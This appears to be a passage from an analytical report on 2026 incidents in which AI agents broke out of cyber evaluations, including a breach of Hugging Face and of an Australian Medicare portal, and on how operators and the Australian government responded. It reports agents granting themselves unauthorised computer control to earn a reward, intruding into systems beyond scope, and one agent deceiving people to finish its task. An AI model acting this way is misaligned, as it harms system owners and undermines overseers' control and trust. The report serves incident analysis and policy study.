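Training can turn small cases like these into habits. OpenAI describes an agent that had to make a post on a test site show a particular time, although the site offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself more control over the computer than the task allowed, changed the time and earned a reward. In one of the training runs for the model that led the Hugging Face attack, such out-of-bounds behaviour became more frequent as training went on.

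### Who supplied the description

In these cases the operator, not the institution whose norm was broken, did most of the sorting, because it held the transcripts.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI in the Hugging Face case hadn't known it was hacking. OpenAI had said that its models were only trying to solve the evaluation, and a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's own analysis thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If Hugging Face had applied the three-tier procedure then, it could have accepted OpenAI's statement as an excuse, since the statement was relevant and Hugging Face's records apparently didn't contradict it. The transcripts made public in August would have reversed the result for the agents, but OpenAI would still have counted as a benign operator under Chocron and colleagues' scheme.

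When companies call an incident unintended, they are usually describing their own intentions. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that agents can be used "in an accidental way, which is what happened here", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is compatible with Albanese's description, because an operator can cause an incident by accident even when the agent deliberately pushes past a refusal.

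The two companies also classified the incidents they disclosed in July differently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company saw a failure of alignment as much as of security. Anthropic considered its own incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure. This view is reasonable, since its models didn't have to break out of anything and had been misinformed about the internet, but it fits Opus 4.7 poorly. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records all three incidents as a malfunction caused by misconfiguration, which leaves out the differences between the models that Anthropic had reported.

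Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, describes the AISI case with his own term, "genie behavior". The term suggests an agent that does what it was asked by means nobody wanted, without malfunctioning or acting from malice. It fits this case because, by AISI's account, the agent deceived people to pursue its task, without being told to. The term leaves open whether the agent knew those people were real.

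Outside investigators had limited access. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but their remit covered mostly one week in July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The earlier training incidents, which might explain where the behaviour came from, were out of scope. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering the second question requires access to the model as well as its records. Anthropic and AISI have said they are arranging METR reviews of their own incidents.

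### What the operators changed

AISI and Anthropic first acted to contain the incidents, without waiting for a finding about intent. AISI ended every run within an hour of its security alert. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and the OECD entry also records a temporary halt in training.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier chances to act, and OpenAI's own timeline supports this. An alert on 27 June led staff to the evaluation, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents brought down a shared internal service. OpenAI found a serious compromise, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The break-in began four days later. If punishment should depend on what an operator knew and did, the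 ten days from 27 June to 7 July matter more than anything the agents wrote.

The lasting repairs concern access, monitoring, the design of tests and training:

- OpenAI is cutting its research systems off from most of the internet and extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning. AISI will require a justification for internet access and watch evaluations as they run.
- AISI is checking that agents can solve its tasks by the intended route. OpenAI had good reason to do the same, because no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and this 22% accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.
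- OpenAI plans changes to several stages of training. Anthropic will train its models further on how far they should go to complete a task, because it thinks Mythos 5 went too far even if it believed it was in a simulation.

This is close to quarantine and to what the proposed schemes prescribe for unintentional violations. None of the operators reports using graded sanctions. Suspending an agent or lowering its reputation would have served little purpose, because a company that can retrain or withdraw its model doesn't need to deter it. The road-data service can't retrain or withdraw other people's agents, so these cases provide little evidence about whether graded sanctions would work there.

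Clear instructions may prevent many violations. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Anthropic likewise thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. OpenAI's comparison changed the software as well as the instructions, so it can't isolate the effect of a stated rule. Many of OpenAI's agents also already knew that the attack was out of scope, so the new instructions can't have worked only by telling them that.

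### What the Australian government changed

Medicare is the only one of the four cases in which a government was the injured party, and the government's response focused on the company. The portal went offline on 15 September. A taskforce was to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether the law suited AI systems, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

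On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law and that OpenAI wasn't expected to face consequences. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of a report doesn't show that no offence took place, particularly as Australian law prohibits computer intrusion. The government published the recommendations without the findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't check the legal reasoning.

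Much of the anger concerned the delay. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read the email the next day and at first rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email was sent. Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email.

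The review therefore recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time. HeadTopics adds that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This protection could have wide effects, since OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

The government also plans a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Mint's *How Australia Plans To Regulate AI Amid Global Safety Concerns* mentions possible criminal liability for failing to prevent harm, though so far the government has promised only to consider options for such an offence. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". A failure-to-prevent offence would let a court examine the company's precautions without first deciding whether its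 agent intended anything, much as Ayres and Balkin propose.
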